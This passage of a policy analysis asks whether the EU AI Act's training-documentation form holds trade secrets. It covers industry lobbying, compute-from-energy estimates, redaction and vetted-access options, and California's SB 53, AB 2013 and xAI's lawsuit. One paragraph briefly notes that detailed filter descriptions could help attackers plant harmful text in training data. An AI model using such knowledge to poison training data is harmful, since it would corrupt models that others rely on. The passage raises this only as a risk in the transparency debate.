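Only Parliament and the member states could oblige every provider to publish the form, by amending Article 53. They could have done so when they passed the Digital Omnibus in 2026, but they left Article 53 unchanged. Marcelin and Apraxine describe a political shift since 2024 towards simpler rules and less red tape, which makes a new publication duty harder to pass.

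## Whether the form's contents are trade secrets

Defenders of the Code also argue that a completed form would contain trade secrets. EU law defines these in Directive 2016/943, the Trade Secrets Directive. Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

1. It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
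2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Companies can meet the condition about value fairly easily, because the Directive's recitals count information as valuable if its disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete. A particular combination of well-known facts can also be secret, so a recipe for training a model might qualify even if every technique in it comes from a published paper.

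Calling something a trade secret doesn't settle whether a company should publish it. The Directive allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, and a company is free to publish its own. The defenders' argument is about the harm publication would do.

### Why companies want to keep the answers private

Finding a good way to train a model is expensive. A company may train many small models to compare mixtures of data, filters and settings, and most of these experiments fail. A rival that reads the company's final choices can skip the failed experiments. If companies had to publish these choices, they would have less reason to pay for the experiments.

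xAI makes this argument in a lawsuit against a California law on training data. It calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later told the court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, and that the law gives competitors a "roadmap", a phrase quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

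Some answers might also help attackers. The form has a field for how the provider detects illegal or otherwise unsuitable data. Someone who wanted to plant harmful text in a model's training data could use a detailed answer to write web pages that get past the filters, though a general answer would help them much less.

Two organisations raised similar concerns when the AI Office first consulted on the Code. SIIA, a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, warned that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted different levels of disclosure for different audiences. It argued that companies shouldn't have to make even model cards public, though many already do, because most people couldn't make sense of the training data. That is a fair point about raw data, but the form contains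 only descriptions and totals.

### What companies asked the drafters to change

Microsoft objected to parts of the documentation in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Neither paper names its author, but *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent them to the economics ministry in February and April 2025.

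The table compares Microsoft's main objections with the third draft by Oliver and Bommasani and the final form from the European Commission.

| What Microsoft objected to documenting | Third draft, March 2025 | Final form, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from standard architecture | Required for models with systemic risk | No such item |
| Exact size of the datasets | Two significant figures | Two for the AI Office, one for national authorities |
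| Methods of making synthetic data | Required | Required |
| Computation needed to run the model | Required | Required |
| Measures to address harmful content and personal data | Required | Measures to detect unsuitable data sources |

Microsoft got what it wanted on architecture in the form, but providers of models with systemic risk must still give the AI Office a high-level description of the architecture in the Model Report. Microsoft had also asked for dataset sizes to be given as ranges, and got a slightly coarser figure for national authorities. It had argued that, for harmful content and personal data, the Act only covers methods of detecting unsuitable sources, and the final wording is closer to that position.

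This doesn't prove that Microsoft caused the changes, since the drafters heard from many other organisations and also made cuts that Microsoft hadn't requested in these papers. They removed the third draft's requirement that providers say which of their products and services had supplied user data. They also removed its fields for evaluation results and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, which had applied where the Model Report didn't already cover them.

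Some of Microsoft's objections had little to do with secrecy. It said that reporting the computation needed to run a model went beyond the Act. It had earlier warned that people might misinterpret such figures if there was no standard way to measure them.

Google complained more broadly in *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page statement in German. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google's German subsidiary sent the statement to members of parliament in February 2025. Google said disclosing too much about parameters, training infrastructure and energy could cause economic harm and create security risks. It was also concerned about trade secrets in its licensing agreements, data collection and processing, and methods of dealing with harmful content.

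Google said companies would have to publish all this information, but the drafters had intended the documentation for the AI Office and downstream providers from the start. In its response to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office's survey on the first draft, the app developers' trade association ACT wanted small companies to be able to redact proprietary information even from the AI Office's copy.

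These companies and associations were therefore objecting to disclosure to regulators and customers, and would presumably object more strongly to publication. But their objections don't reliably show which answers are sensitive, because a company has reasons to want a shorter form whether or not its answers are secret, and Google's statement treats total energy use much like the details of a licensing deal.

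### Applying the definition item by item

For most models, companies already publish the name, the release date, the licence, the acceptable use policy and the kinds of input and output the model handles, so these can't be trade secrets. There may be exceptions, such as a model that a company supplies to a few clients on privately negotiated terms.

Downstream providers also receive some information that companies don't always publish, including a range for the number of parameters, the general sources of the data, and up to 300 words on how the model's provider cleaned and processed it. A company can share a trade secret with a thousand customers and keep its legal protection, as long as they all have to keep it confidential and other people in the industry still can't easily get it.

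Keeping the information secret would be hard because a downstream provider only has to intend to build on the model, so it could be a competitor. Article 53(7) of the Act extends confidentiality to what downstream providers receive, but the form is now less clear about this. The confidentiality note in the third draft covered information shared with the authorities and downstream providers, while the note in the final form mentions only the authorities. A careful model provider would put a confidentiality clause in its contracts. A model provider that sent the information to anyone who opened an account, without such a clause, would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it.

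Most of the information in the form isn't worth much to a competitor. A competitor gains little from learning that a company used web crawling and synthetic data, or that a model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters. The description of data processing could be more useful, depending on how much detail the provider includes.

The answers most likely to be trade secrets are among those that only the authorities can request, though this too depends largely on how detailed the answers are. The form includes a sample answer about training, in which a provider first trains a model to predict the next word and then trains it on people's preferences. Every specialist knows this method, so such a general answer would probably not be a trade secret. An answer that identified the best of 50 data mixtures the company had tested probably would be.

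Methods of making synthetic data have a good claim to protection, because a rival could copy them directly. The terms on which a company licensed data also have a good claim, and the supplier may have insisted on keeping them confidential. The exact amount of training data has some value too because, combined with the number of parameters, it shows how the company balanced model size against data.

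The trade secret claim is weaker for the languages in the data and the work on bias. Customers can learn something about the languages by testing the model, which is a lawful way to discover a secret under the Directive. A detailed method for reducing bias might be valuable, but a statement that the provider did nothing about bias gives a rival nothing to copy. The provider might lose customers over that statement and argue that the loss counts as commercial harm, but this would be an odd use of trade secret law.

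Compute and energy figures are totals, so they don't reveal a method. IBM and Writer have published their energy figures, which suggests that publication isn't ruinous, though it doesn't make other companies' figures public.

### What an energy figure gives away

Energy use reveals roughly how much compute a company used, though it seems like the easiest figure to publish. The form's sample figure for a training run is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, the run would take 6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 16.7 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would use about 17 gigawatt-hours.

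A competitor could use this figure to estimate how many operations the run took. If it guessed that each chip performed between 3 and 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and drew between 0.9 and 1.4 kilowatts, its estimate would be between 1.3 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate would be worse if the competitor didn't know which chips the company used.

The competitor could then estimate the amount of training data, using the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If it knew that the model had between 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would imply between 4 and 8 trillion tokens. The estimate is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large ones do.

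Defenders can therefore correctly say that a company can't publish its energy use and keep its compute secret. But the compute total shows only the scale of the training. A competitor would still have to do the expensive work of discovering which data and methods to use.

The link between compute and energy use also helps the critics because the form allows providers to estimate energy use from their computing resources. A company that knows its compute can therefore usually give at least a rough figure.

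### Ranges, delays, redaction and vetted access

Providers could publish the ranges they already prepare for national authorities, which would take little extra work and protect the exact figures. But the highest range for parameters is "over 1 trillion", so a model with 1.1 trillion parameters would look the same as one with 5 trillion. Training time has a similar problem, because the top range is more than six months.

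The form has no ranges for energy, so the Commission would have to add some. A range of 10 to 30 gigawatt-hours would partly hide the compute in the example above, but the journalist could still learn that the model used at least five times as much energy as one trained on 2 gigawatt-hours. The written answers, which matter more to the researcher, can't be given as ranges.

Another option is to publish the form a year or two after the model's release, when the details are less useful to competitors. The journalist could still compare companies' energy use over time, but the city would get the information too late because it needs it before buying a model. Delay also might not protect companies well, because they can reuse data and methods from one model to the next.

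Redaction would work better for the written answers. A provider could publish the whole form, black out the trade secrets and give a reason for each redaction. But the provider would decide for itself what counts as a trade secret, and would probably black out whatever it already prefers not to publish. The AI Office could compare the redacted version with the original only if it had grounds to request the original.

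The last option is a scheme for vetted researchers, like the one for large online platforms in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. National regulators approve researchers who belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The researchers must study systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets.

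Under a similar scheme, the researcher who studies bias could read how several companies had filtered their data and publish a comparison without revealing the methods. But Article 40 wasn't written for AI models, so lawmakers would need to pass new rules. Getting approval for each project would take time, and the public would have to trust conclusions it couldn't check. Companies might also worry that researchers would later work for a competitor.

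### Two California laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to publish information about their models but lets them redact trade secrets. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a transparency report for each new model, with information such as its release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. The larger companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that redacts trade secrets must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years.

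AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and any cleaning or processing. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no exception for trade secrets.

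xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. The next day it published a short summary of its data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general terms. It hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also failed to convince the judge that no consumer could use this information to evaluate AI models.

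The ruling wasn't a complete defeat for xAI. The judge wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). PPC Land connects this remark to xAI's claim that the law violates its freedom of speech. xAI has appealed, and the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

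European courts don't have to follow this American ruling, which applied the US Constitution at an early stage of a case about training data. They would apply the Trade Secrets Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business but allows proportionate limits on both. It would still be sensible to demand specifics, as the judge did, from a European company that called its whole form a trade secret.

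Disclosures prompted by the California laws could matter more in Europe than the ruling does. Once a company has put a model's intended uses or data sources on its website, that information is no longer secret in the EU.
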